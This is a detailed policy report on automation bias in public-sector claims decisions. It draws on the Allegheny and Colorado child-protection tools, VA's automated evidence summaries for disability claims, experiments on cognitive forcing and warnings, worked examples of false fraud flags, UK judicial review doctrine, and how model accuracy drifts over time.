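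Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* summarises an evaluation that combined a randomised trial with a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, where caseworkers could use a chatbot in their daily work. Their use of it tended to decline during the pilot. The decline could reflect aversion to the chatbot, or caseworkers may have used it only for unfamiliar cases and soon needed it less. In the trial, the advice was hard to avoid because a suggestion appeared with every question, and hard to check because the researchers had asked caseworkers not to look anything up.

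### When the decisions are real

The closest field test of wrong advice happened by accident. In August 2016, Allegheny County introduced a tool to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It scored each report from 1 to 20. If it predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it marked the report as a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it. A software fault fed some wrong inputs into the calculation. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

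Staff investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake, so they overruled wrong marks more often than right ones. Some of the wrongly marked families would have been investigated anyway, since staff investigated about 45% of reports overall both before and after the tool arrived. The wrong marks may therefore have raised the investigation rate for these reports by around 12 percentage points. The true figure is probably lower, because most of the scoring errors were small and a report wrongly marked as mandatory was likely to be riskier than average.

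The Allegheny staff were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Scores that were too high showed no such clear pattern, except in the top band. The staff were therefore good at avoiding omission errors but less good at avoiding commission errors. This matters for benefits because a false fraud flag is a score that is too high, and a reviewer who upholds one makes a commission error.

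One reason may be that the two mistakes have different consequences. A child protection worker who ignores a low score and investigates can find out what is happening in the home, but one who ignores a high score may leave a child in danger. A benefits reviewer may feel similar pressure if managers notice missed fraud more than wrongful refusals.

Here, a "wrong" score is one that differs from what the model should have calculated. A correctly calculated score could still be wrong about the child, and the study does not show how often staff caught that.

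A randomised trial in a large Colorado county tested whether a similar tool helped children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children whose families had been reported between November 2020 and March 2022. The teams deciding whether to investigate could see a risk score for a random selection of families. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the comparison group, although the teams investigated the same overall share of families in both groups. The teams also did not investigate more of the high-scoring children when they could see the score. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score prompted them to think about how a family's circumstances had changed.

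The design of the tool probably helped. It used the family's history but not the new allegation. Teams of about five people heard a full account of the allegation before anyone looked up the score, so they always had important evidence that the tool lacked. The trial shows that staff can use a tool well without always following it. However, it compared having a score with not having one and did not test how teams handled wrong scores, so it does not show how often they were misled.

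Lee and colleagues tested whether showing admissions officers a different score would change their decisions. At a selective American university, they built two equally good models to predict which of 19,545 applicants would be admitted, and randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. The models gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 73% of applicants. Among these, applicants whose higher score was shown were admitted 0.42 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

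This is weaker evidence than it first appears that experienced staff don't defer. The university admitted only 5.4% of applicants, and the results can't rule out an effect of one percentage point, almost a fifth of that rate. In about seven out of ten disagreements, the scores were only one or two steps apart. Officers also used the score mainly to decide which applications to read first, and no score triggered a rejection. A benefit flag that holds up a payment until someone clears it is a much stronger prompt than a score used this way.

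Similarly, Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed front-line public workers and found that they rarely deferred to the tool and that most combined its output with their own judgement. But interviews are a weak way to detect automation bias, because people can't report contrary evidence they failed to notice. The Los Angeles caseworkers, who couldn't judge their chatbot's accuracy, would have been unreliable sources on how much they depended on it.

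Officials who often overrule a recommendation may also be judging badly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) examines judges who set bail with the help of an algorithm. Most did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, though a minority did better. In a laboratory experiment that Lee and colleagues cite, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that people monitoring automated recommendations were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate. The Allegheny staff did the reverse, plausibly because they had phone calls and case records to compare with the score.

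### What makes officials defer more or less

Access to separate evidence seems to matter most. The Allegheny staff could check the original records even while the software was misreading them, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped, and question whether staff hired later would do as well. They also suggest that if the tool had displayed a summary of its inputs, staff might have found the fault sooner, or might have trusted the summary and stopped reading the records.

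The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's errors when corrections took extra effort, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. The effect of time pressure is less clear. Earlier research linked it to more over-reliance, but in *Stuck on Suggestions* the medical experts abandoned right answers about as often with a time limit as without one, although their mistakes were larger with the limit.

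Officials may also follow a recommendation they know is wrong because they can overrule only so many. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker with a limited number of overrides. The best strategy is to use an override only if it gains more now than it is expected to gain if saved. Suppose two cases remain and the caseworker has one override left. Half of all cases offer no gain from an override, and the rest offer a gain of 100 on average. Saving the override for the last case is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the caseworker should let a mistake in the first case stand if correcting it would gain only 40.

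Records from homelessness services in St. Louis fit part of this account. Caseworkers departed from the usual pattern of placements more often when places in scarce housing had just become free. They also did so more often on Mondays and early in the financial year, which could reflect staffing and intake schedules. The researchers inferred the usual pattern from past decisions, so the data don't show caseworkers rejecting a computer's recommendation. Still, the model includes a kind of deference that isn't automation bias. An official who upholds a false flag because a manager questions every override has noticed the evidence but decided that acting on it isn't worth the scrutiny. The claimant loses the money in either case, and the wrongful uphold rate includes both kinds of deference.

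Several of these factors help explain why laboratory studies tend to find more bias than field studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that did not find bias used experts doing their own kind of work. Three studies with experts on realistic tasks found some bias, but much less.

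Expertise can't be the whole explanation, because wrong advice also misled the Los Angeles caseworkers, who were experienced professionals. Laboratory studies also deliberately include many wrong recommendations, so the bias has more chances to appear. Researchers usually can't do this in the field, because it would be unethical to give officials false information about real people. Field studies tend to measure whether a tool changes decisions or improves results on average, and a tool can do both even when the wrongful uphold rate is high.

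Officials may also defer to an algorithm more at work than in short experiments. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that pilots defer to systems they have used for years and found reliable, whereas participants in their study were using the algorithm for the first time. An official who has seen many correct flags has good grounds to trust the next one, and may have stopped looking for signs that it is wrong.

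None of these experiments tested officials who decide benefit claims, and conditions vary widely between benefit offices. DWP's staff can't defer to the risk score for a Universal Credit advance because they never see it. HMRC's temporary staff suspended Child Benefit with little evidence beyond the travel match, so their position was closer to that of the Los Angeles caseworkers than that of the Allegheny screeners.

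## How does over-reliance lead to denials in a working claims office?

At the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), an official who relies on a summary from the Automated Decision Support software can deny a valid claim because the software missed a record. VA's inspector general has found faulty summaries and wrong decisions in the same group of claims, but nobody has measured how often the faulty summaries caused the wrong decisions.

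### From a missing record to a denial

VA pays monthly compensation for illnesses and injuries that military service caused or made worse. An official called a rater scores each condition from 0% to 100%, and a higher score brings a larger payment. Traditionally, another employee gathered the evidence before the rater saw the claim, but Automated Decision Support now does much of this work for many conditions.

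VA first used the tool in December 2021, for veterans with high blood pressure who wanted a higher rating. The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military, reports that the tool now handles more than 170 of VA's diagnostic codes. Hogan (2026) investigated the tool in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, written for The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University. According to KSL, which republished the article, the tool was handling 50,000 claims a month by April 2026, and VA plans to use it on 90% of all claims by the end of 2027.

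The tool first collects medical records from VA and from the veteran's military service. It converts scanned pages into text, searches them and writes the summary. It then assesses whether the evidence is sufficient. If so, the claim goes to a rater, and if not, the tool orders a medical examination. For some death benefits, VA also automates the decision. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined that process.

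A gap in the summary can lead to a denial if the rater doesn't check the full file. VA rates high blood pressure on the "predominant", or most common, reading. Suppose three of a veteran's five readings from the past year are high enough for a higher rating. If the summary misses two of those three, it shows one high reading and two lower ones. A rater who uses only the summary will then make an omission error and deny an increase that the full file supports.

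The tool can also wrongly mark a claim as ready. The veteran then gets no examination, and the rater may refuse the claim for lack of evidence that the examination would have supplied. This is known as a "duty-to-assist" error because the law requires VA to help veterans gather evidence. KSL describes a 2025 appeal in which VA had refused an asthma claim without arranging an asthma examination. The appeals board found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the veteran's service records and sent the claim back. The case fits this sequence closely, but it doesn't show that the rater relied on the summary or that the veteran qualified.

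### The 2023 hypertension review

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined 183 claims from the tool's first ten months. (VBA, the Veterans Benefits Administration, handles claims for VA.) All were from veterans seeking a higher rating for high blood pressure (hypertension). The inspectors drew two random samples and checked each claim against the full file.

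| Claims completed | Total | Sampled | Deficient summaries | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to May 2022 | 97 | 30 | 11 (37%) | 8 |
| June to September 2022 | 86 | 30 | 17 (57%) | 8 |
| Both periods | 183 | 60 | 28 (47%) | 16 (27%) |

Some summaries left out blood pressure readings or medicines. One listed a reading from 1902 for a veteran born in 1959 and presented oxygen levels as blood pressure. The inspectors took the second sample after VA told them it had changed the software. The samples are too small to prove that the summaries got worse, but they show no sign of improvement.

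The inspectors blamed the wrong decisions mainly on confusing guidance. In December 2021, a leader of the automation project had emailed the Boise office, where the project began, to say that one blood pressure reading could be enough to decide a claim, as long as it was consistent with the other evidence and not taken while the veteran was in distress. But VA's manual required three readings in an examination for this type of claim. Raters told the inspectors that they would decide a traditional claim differently from an automated one.

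In one case, a rater refused an increase based on a single reading, without ordering an examination. The inspectors called this denial premature. An examination might have supported a higher rating or confirmed the existing one.

VA's lawyers advised that the law did not forbid relying on one reading, but a VA medical opinion held that one was not enough. VA settled on three readings in January 2023. It then rechecked 35 automated claims that raters had decided from a single reading, and 27 needed correction. These mistakes are not automation bias, because the raters were following a manager's instruction rather than deferring to software.

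The clearest sign of over-reliance in the review is a case that went in the veteran's favour. A medical centre had taken three readings on the same day, and only one was high enough for a higher rating. The summary listed that reading and one of the other two. The rater appears to have looked only at the summary, and granted an increase that the full record did not support. The same habit would cause a wrongful denial if the summary left out a high reading.

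Raters also admitted to the inspectors that they risked using only the summary, despite a printed warning that it did not cover every source. But the inspectors did not report how many of the 16 wrong decisions involved one of the 28 deficient summaries, so the number could be anywhere from one to 16. They also did not compare these raters with others deciding the same claims without a summary. The review therefore shows that automation bias could occur and probably did at least once, but not how common it was.

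VA replied that the tool had no direct link to the accuracy of decisions. It said early quality checks had found 97% of ratings on automated hypertension claims accurate, compared with 94.89% for other claims. The comparison is useful, but VA did not say how many checks it had done, and the automated claims may have been easier. VA had checked the decision in only three of the 183 claims the inspectors reviewed.

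An internal VA review of 167 of the summaries reported 100% accuracy, but a contractor later found errors in all 37 that it examined. VA explained that the internal review had counted a deficiency as an error only if the software's logic was faulty.

The VA Office of Inspector General has since closed all four of its recommendations as implemented. It closed the one on clearer guidance in November 2024, the one on quality checks in September 2025, and the ones on more accurate summaries and better measures of speed in December 2025. Closure means the inspectors accepted VA's evidence of progress, but it does not provide a new error rate.

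### What the 2026 figures show

According to KSL, VA counted more than 66,000 errors in gathering evidence in fiscal year 2021, just before the tool's launch, and over 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. A veteran who disagrees with a decision can ask for a higher-level review by another official. The share of these reviews that sent the claim back rose from about 23% to 35% over the same period.

VA says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors. Its press secretary attributed the rise to appeals, saying that higher-level reviews of denials had quadrupled between 2020 and 2026. VA counts these errors only when a veteran appeals, so more appeals will reveal more errors even if the quality of its work stays the same. Four times 66,000 is 264,000, so a fourfold increase in appeals could explain about three quarters of the rise. This estimate is rough because VA's comparison starts a year earlier.

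More appeals alone would not raise the share that VA sends back, and the press secretary did not address that figure. The mix of appeals may have changed, or VA's work may have worsened for reasons unrelated to the tool. The 2022 PACT Act extended benefits to many more veterans who had been near burn pits and other toxic hazards, which led to more claims and more complicated rules. The War Horse reports that VA added over 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, and that some people blame their inexperience for a fall in accuracy.

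The timing doesn't point clearly to the tool either. By VA's measure, which scores each medical condition separately, accuracy was close to 97% until spring 2022, fell to 90% around the end of 2024, and had recovered to about 94% by spring 2026. VA was expanding the tool throughout. The measure also counts wrongful approvals, so it is a poor guide to denials, and it makes whole claims look more accurate than they are. If the decision on each condition has a 94% chance of being correct, and mistakes are unrelated, a claim with three conditions has an 83% chance of being fully correct (0.94³). Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* gives VA's accuracy for whole claims as 83.31%.

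Staff accounts are better evidence that the tool leaves things out. The American Legion, a veterans' organisation, visited offices in Chicago, Louisville and San Juan in 2025, where employees reported that the tool frequently missed critical evidence. AFGE, the union that represents claims processors, also complains in its *Statement for the Record* (2026) that automation marks claims as ready to rate when they are not. These employees had noticed the mistakes and could correct them, but the omissions most likely to cause a denial are those that nobody notices.

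The published figures don't separate claims the tool handled from claims it didn't. They therefore can't support either VA's confidence that the tool is harmless or the certainty of a veterans' appeals lawyer, who told The Beam there was "no doubt" that the tool contributed to the errors.

VA could settle the question with a randomised trial that assigns similar claims either to the tool or to employees who gather evidence by hand. Senior reviewers would then search the full file for every claim, including those that nobody appealed, without knowing which group it came from. If the tool's group had more wrongful denials, the tool would be the cause. To measure automation bias itself, VA would also need to have other raters decide the claims with deficient summaries, this time without any summary.

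VA could also learn from its existing records, because it introduced the tool at different times for different conditions and offices. Suppose the share of reviews sent back had risen from 23% to 35% for conditions that VA automated early, and from 23% to 33% for conditions it had not yet automated. Ten points of the 12-point rise would then probably have come from something else, such as new staff or a change in who appealed, and the tool might account for the other two.

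### Why a rater might not open the full file

VA employees work under heavy pressure to decide claims quickly. MeriTalk reports that VA completed a record 3 million claims in fiscal year 2025. The average time per claim has fallen from 141 days to 81 since January 2025, and the head of the department wants to cut it to between 30 and 40. At a July 2026 hearing covered by FedScoop, a member of Congress said that VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. The War Horse reports that VA raised mandatory overtime from 20 to 25 hours a month.

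Some claim files contain thousands of pages. AFGE gives a simplified example of the daily quota as eight claims in an eight-hour day, or one hour per claim. Even at ten seconds a page, reading a 1,000-page file would take almost three hours. Raters may also have to open separate systems for some military and medical records, and AFGE says managers don't consistently reduce the quota when the software fails.

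The tool can save time without encouraging anyone to skip evidence, because a rater who receives all the records sooner can still read them. A former VA automation director told The War Horse that gathering evidence, understanding it and giving the veteran a decision took up about 86% of the time a claim was pending, and that the decision itself was one of the quickest parts.

VA gives raters conflicting messages. Its lawyers saw little legal risk in relying on one blood pressure reading, partly because raters had to review all the evidence whatever the summary contained. In April 2026, the senior benefits official Margarita Devlin told Congress that the tools let staff decide "without having to look through thousands of pages of medical records". She also described screens that show employees that a requirement "has been satisfied". Another VA official told the same hearing that raters could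 look for anything missing. To do that, a rater needs time and a reason to suspect a gap.

Raters will probably hear about a missed quota sooner than a missed document. VA's quality reviewers check three to five randomly chosen claims from each rater a month. At AFGE's illustrative pace of eight claims a day, that would be only 2% or 3% of the rater's work. In the claims that aren't checked, a missed document may be found only if the veteran appeals.

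None of this proves that pressure makes raters trust the summary, and officials can skip checks even when they have no software to rely on. The VA Office of Inspector General (2025) investigated an employee who approved rating decisions without the required reviews. Hennings (2026) reports in *Thousands of VA Disability Decisions Rubber-Stamped Without Review* that the employee worked in Philadelphia and authorised about 85,300 claims, roughly 19 times the national average.

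Overruling software can also take more work than accepting its output. Unlike Automated Decision Support, which has no single recommendation to overrule, VA's separate rating software suggests ratings and payment start dates. It also warns staff about possible mistakes. Employees must give a reason to override the software but not to accept its suggestion, and the software records the override.

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA's Process for System Overrides* (2026) estimated that staff overrode the software 50,800 times between April and September 2024. About 9,900 of these overrides were unjustified or poorly explained, but in 4,700 of those the override was correct and only the explanation was inadequate. About 90% of the overrides were therefore correct. The review sampled only overrides, so it could not show how often staff had accepted a wrong suggestion.

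VA's oversight of overrides has been too weak to support the conclusion that raters avoid them for fear of punishment. In 2020, VA stopped requiring its quality teams to review overrides, and FedScoop's *VA OIG* reports that some office staff didn't know the oversight tools existed. Employees got little feedback on whether their overrides were right. The inspectors recommended closer monitoring, and VA is testing a new override dashboard that it aims to finish by the end of December 2026. If managers use it to question overrides without also checking accepted suggestions, raters will have more reason to leave a wrong suggestion alone.

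## What makes human review an effective check?

Human review protects claimants when officials have evidence the tool doesn't have, time to read it, and the power and a reason to disagree with the tool. Many agencies promise review without showing that theirs meets these conditions. Researchers have tested several ways to make people rely less on a tool's advice, and most work in some settings but fail in others.

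### The case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that these policies assume, without examination, that officials can recognise and correct a tool's mistakes. The research he reviews suggests that people mostly can't. He thinks the policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed tool seem safe enough to use and lets the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

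VA has assured Congress that a trained employee decides every disability claim. Even if that is true, it is not evidence of how often employees notice when a summary leaves something out.

Green wants an agency to justify using a tool at all, and to produce evidence that its planned oversight works, before adopting the tool. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could adopt the tool only if the public approved. For a tool that flags possible fraud, suitable evidence might be a trial in which reviewers decide made-up cases with known answers, including some that were wrongly flagged.

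Other researchers accept much of this criticism but think agencies can design review well. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which fatigue can weaken), and the motivation to do the job properly. Oversight is ineffective if any one of these is missing. The Arkansas nurses had no power to change a person's hours, and the Michigan staff who had never heard of the scheme for disabled workers lacked the necessary knowledge.

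Motivation may be the hardest condition to maintain. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses.

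A longer study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with students. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't see whether their corrections changed anything. A new filter made the task more interesting by letting them choose which conversations to examine, but they still doubted that their work mattered. A benefits official who never learns that a tribunal overturned a refusal similarly lacks feedback on their work.

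Green and his critics disagree mainly about how often agencies can meet the four conditions. Allegheny County staff overruled many false scores, which shows that agencies can meet them. But professional experience isn't enough, since Los Angeles caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Because the results are mixed, Green's demand for evidence before launch seems reasonable even to someone more optimistic than he is about design.

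### Hiding the advice, or delaying it

The simplest remedy is to hide the score from reviewers so that they can't defer to it, as DWP does for Universal Credit advances. Reviewers may still guess that a case is suspicious if they receive only flagged files. They also lose any useful information in the score, though this loss is small if the score only selects cases for checking. Hiding the tool's output is impossible when the output is itself the evidence, as with VA's summaries.

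Another approach is to show the advice only after the official has made a judgment. This is a form of cognitive forcing, or designing a system so that people have to think about a case before accepting a recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

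Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the advice. The table shows what happened when the AI was wrong.

| Design | Followed the wrong suggestion | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |

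When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers, but people with no AI still did much better. Forcing did not improve accuracy overall, as people scored 57% across all questions with the forcing designs and 56% with the ordinary ones. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the results don't show that deciding before seeing the AI's answer is better than just waiting for it.

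People also tended to dislike the designs that protected them most. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, the forcing designs clearly helped only participants who enjoy demanding mental work.

A later experiment is closer to government work. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, modelled their test on RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements how likely three defendants were to be guilty. The AI was wrong about the last defendant. Of the participants who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who saw the assessment first.

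Most of this advantage disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change it. Only 43% of them then gave the right answer, against 34% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance. Few people in either group adopted the AI's answer outright, and many chose "medium" instead. An agency may therefore gain little by asking for a first judgment if the official can then revise it without a record. It could instead record the first answer and send cases where the official and the AI disagree to a colleague.

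Another option is to show the advice only when the person and the tool disagree. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this with 86 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. Participants accepted wrong advice in 0.9% of decisions under this design, compared with 2.1% when advice always appeared immediately. But in another 1.9% of decisions, the person had independently made the same mistake as the AI, so no advice appeared, and in total more decisions matched a wrong AI answer under the new design. In a benefits office, a confusing bank statement could mislead the official and the software in the same way.

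Evidence from other fields is also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested such designs in single sessions. A claims official would see the same screen thousands of times and might learn to enter any first answer just to reach the advice.

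### Changing what is in the queue

If every file in a review queue carries a flag, officials may treat being in the queue as evidence of fraud. An agency can weaken this inference by adding randomly chosen claims that the tool did not flag, as long as reviewers can't tell which are which. The experiments above tested how and when advice appears, not how an agency fills the queue, so this benefit is plausible but unproven.

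Adding random unflagged claims to the review exposes more people to a mistaken refusal. In the worked example, the tool flags 6,100 of 100,000 claims. If the agency adds 610 unflagged claims, about 605 of them proper, and reviewers wrongly refuse 10% of the proper ones, that creates about 60 more wrongful denials. Adding 6,100 random claims would create about 600, more than the 490 that result from the flags at the same rate. Reviewers might make fewer mistakes on ordinary files than on flagged ones, but keeping the random share small is still safer.

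Test cases avoid this risk because they involve no real claimant. The agency writes a file for a fictional person who clearly qualifies, attaches a false flag and sees whether the reviewer upholds it. This measures the wrongful uphold rate directly and might also keep reviewers alert. *The extended hollowed mind* similarly proposes measuring how often people correct errors that researchers have planted and how long they spend checking.

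Test cases take time to write and must look real, since reviewers who recognise a test will take more care than usual. The agency also needs many of them. If an office upholds 40% of the false flags in 400 test cases, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. With 40 cases it is about 15 points, which is too wide to judge an individual official.

### Explanations and warnings

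Many experiments, though not all, have found that explanations don't help people notice a tool's bad recommendations, perhaps because people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the tool is competent. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a reason why the results conflict. In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when using them to check the answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

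A travel flag labelled "high risk: unusual journey pattern" gives an HMRC official nothing to check. A flag that shows the outbound flight, the missing return and the latest payslip from a Belfast employer would let the official spot the mistake in a minute. VA's summaries could similarly link each blood pressure reading to its page in the file. The links would help reviewers catch a misread number, but wouldn't help them find a reading that the software had missed.

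There is less evidence that showing the tool's uncertainty helps. In the meal experiment, stating the AI's confidence when it was unsure made no significant difference. Kokje and colleagues gave participants a score for how alike the two faces were, and this did not help either. Warnings about a tool's general accuracy may do more. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024), a guide for UK public bodies, mentions early evidence from simulated trials that such warnings make judges less dependent on weak risk scores. For the invented fraud tool, an accurate warning would be that four in five flags are false. Adding this warning costs almost nothing, but the agency has to know the figure.

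### A second reviewer, more time and written reasons

A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistakes if the two work independently. In the worked example, a first reviewer with a 40% wrongful uphold rate proposes 3,040 denials, 1,960 of them wrongful. If a second reviewer makes unrelated mistakes at the same rate, and the agency refuses a claim only when both would deny it, wrongful denials fall to 784 (4,900 × 0.4 × 0.4). Justified denials also fall, from 1,080 to 972, because the second reviewer misses some improper claims that the first caught.

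Two reviewers of the same case read the same documents, so their mistakes will overlap. If the second reviewer upholds 70% of the first reviewer's 1,960 wrongful denials, 1,372 remain. A second reviewer who can see the first decision may also defer to it. The second sign-off can even become a formality, as it did when a VA employee in Philadelphia approved decisions without the required reviews.

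Giving reviewers more time addresses a more basic problem, which is that they have too many cases and too little time for each. Green told the Financial Times that people who oversee other algorithms also have tight schedules and many cases, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). An extra half hour on each of the 6,100 flagged claims would take 3,050 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs for a year. If this lowered the wrongful uphold rate from 40% to 10%, it would prevent 1,470 wrongful denials, or one for about every two hours of added review. No experiment shows that half an hour would achieve this, but an agency could test it cheaply.

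Officials also need authority to act on what they find. But more freedom doesn't always improve decisions, as shown by the bail judges who did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. Zerilli and colleagues recommend preventing staff from altering a computer's output on tasks that computers do clearly better. That makes sense for adding up a claimant's earnings, but much less for deciding whether someone has moved abroad when the tool uses only airline data and the official has payslips.

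Agencies can also change which decisions need an explanation. VA requires a reason only when staff override its rating software. An agency could instead require officials to cite evidence other than the flag for each denial. In the worked example, reviewers uphold 3,040 flags and clear 3,060, so explaining every denial would take about as many written reasons as explaining every override. Zerilli and colleagues report that holding people accountable for their decisions seems to reduce automation bias. Officials may paste in standard phrases, so someone has to read a sample of the reasons and compare them with the files.

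### How much better review would save

In the earlier worked example, officials reading the same files without flags were assumed to refuse 25% of the proper claims. With the higher and lower uphold rates, this refusal rate gives three possible outcomes for the 4,900 false flags.

| Wrongful uphold rate | Wrongful denials | Justified denials | Share of denials that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|
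| 40%, with automation bias | 1,960 | 1,080 | 64% |
| 25%, as if reviewers saw no flag | 1,225 | 1,080 | 53% |
| 10%, with better files as well | 490 | 1,080 | 31% |

Cutting the rate from 40% to 10% saves 1,470 people from a wrongful denial. Only half of that comes from removing automation bias, and the rest depends on ordinary improvements such as clearer documents, better training and checks of other records, like HMRC's payroll check.

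The figures in the table are based on reviewers continuing to uphold 90% of correct flags. If they become more sceptical of every flag and uphold only 80%, another 120 improper claims go through. An agency that changes its review process should therefore measure both how often reviewers uphold correct flags and how often they overturn incorrect ones.

Even at 10%, nearly a third of the denials are wrongful. Better review also doesn't help people whose payments stop before the review begins, and it doesn't reduce the number of false flags the tool produces. If the tool's false positive rate doubled, wrongful denials would rise from 490 to 980 with no change in the quality of review.

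### When has an official really decided?

UK administrative law may give claimants a way to challenge a review that was only a formality. When Parliament gives an official discretion, the official must actually exercise it. An official who applies a fixed policy without considering the individual case has "fettered" their discretion, and a court can cancel the decision. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) suggest in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* that officials who follow a computer's prompt without reflection could be breaking this rule.

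In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister had refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court cancelled the refusal because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. If an official refuses every claim that a tool scores as high risk, a claimant could likewise argue that the tool, or the company that built it, made the decision.

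Two other rules might apply. An official must take account of relevant considerations, which could include payslips that contradict a travel match. The official must also make reasonable enquiries into the facts, a duty lawyers associate with the *Tameside* case of the 1970s. These rules may suit benefit claims better than the rule against fettering discretion, because many benefits leave the official no discretion. Anyone who meets the conditions is entitled to the money, so the dispute is about the facts.

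The legal test concerns how the official reached the decision, not whether it was correct. An official who reads and considers the payslips but still wrongly believes the travel match has probably exercised judgment, so the claimant would need an ordinary appeal on the facts. If a claimant wins a judicial review, the court usually sends the case back for a new decision, which may be another refusal.

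When Kazim and Tomlinson wrote in 2023, UK courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias. Zerilli and colleagues found that automation bias was not a major concern in disputes about fair procedure in any of the six other countries they examined, including Australia, Germany and the United States. They expect more litigation over government algorithms.

A large part of the difficulty is proving that a whole office defers to its software. A claimant can point to a payslip that the decision letter ignored, but proving deference across an office requires figures on how often officials depart from the software's advice. Kazim and Tomlinson warn that agencies may not collect such figures in enough detail, or publish them.

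According to Agudo and colleagues, officials using RisCanvi disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend. These figures suggest deference but don't establish it, because the 3.2% covers all ratings and the officials may have been right to accept most of the low ones. A court would want the disagreement rate for high-risk ratings alone, and some record of what the officials had read before they agreed.

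## Why does a tool that was accurate at launch become less accurate?

A tool becomes less accurate when it isn't updated to reflect changes in the claims, in what the facts in them mean, or in the rules for judging them. The best measurements come from proxy means tests, which are formulas that estimate a household's poverty from visible traits. Their errors grow each year that an agency goes without updating them. Retraining a model on newer data often helps, but an agency that retrains a model on its own past decisions can build old mistakes into the new version.

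### What can change

Let x be the facts about a claim that a tool uses, and y whether the claim is really proper or improper. A model fitted to past claims works best on new claims that resemble them.

The mix of people who apply can change, which alters P(x), the share of claims with each set of facts. Suppose the invented fraud tool from the worked example flags 2% of proper claims from employees and 20% of those from self-employed people, whose income is irregular. If one proper claim in six comes from a self-employed person, the overall false positive rate is 5% (5/6 × 2% + 1/6 × 20%). If the self-employed share doubles to one in three, the overall rate rises to 8%, even though the rate for each group is unchanged.

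Improper claims can also become more or less common, which changes the base rate, P(y). If the base rate fell from 2% to 1% and improper claims still looked the same, the tool would still flag 60% of them and 5% of proper claims. Out of 100,000 claims, it would produce 600 correct flags and 4,950 false ones, so 11% of its flags would be correct instead of 20%. If reviewers upheld 10% of false flags, wrongful denials would rise only from 490 to 495. But reviewers who got used to the old flags would now be trusting flags that are correct about half as often.

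Finally, the probability that a claim with particular facts is improper, P(y|x), can change. Suppose a tool flags people who have had three addresses in a year because many such people in past cases had given a false address. If rents rise and honest tenants start moving more often, three addresses become much weaker evidence of fraud.

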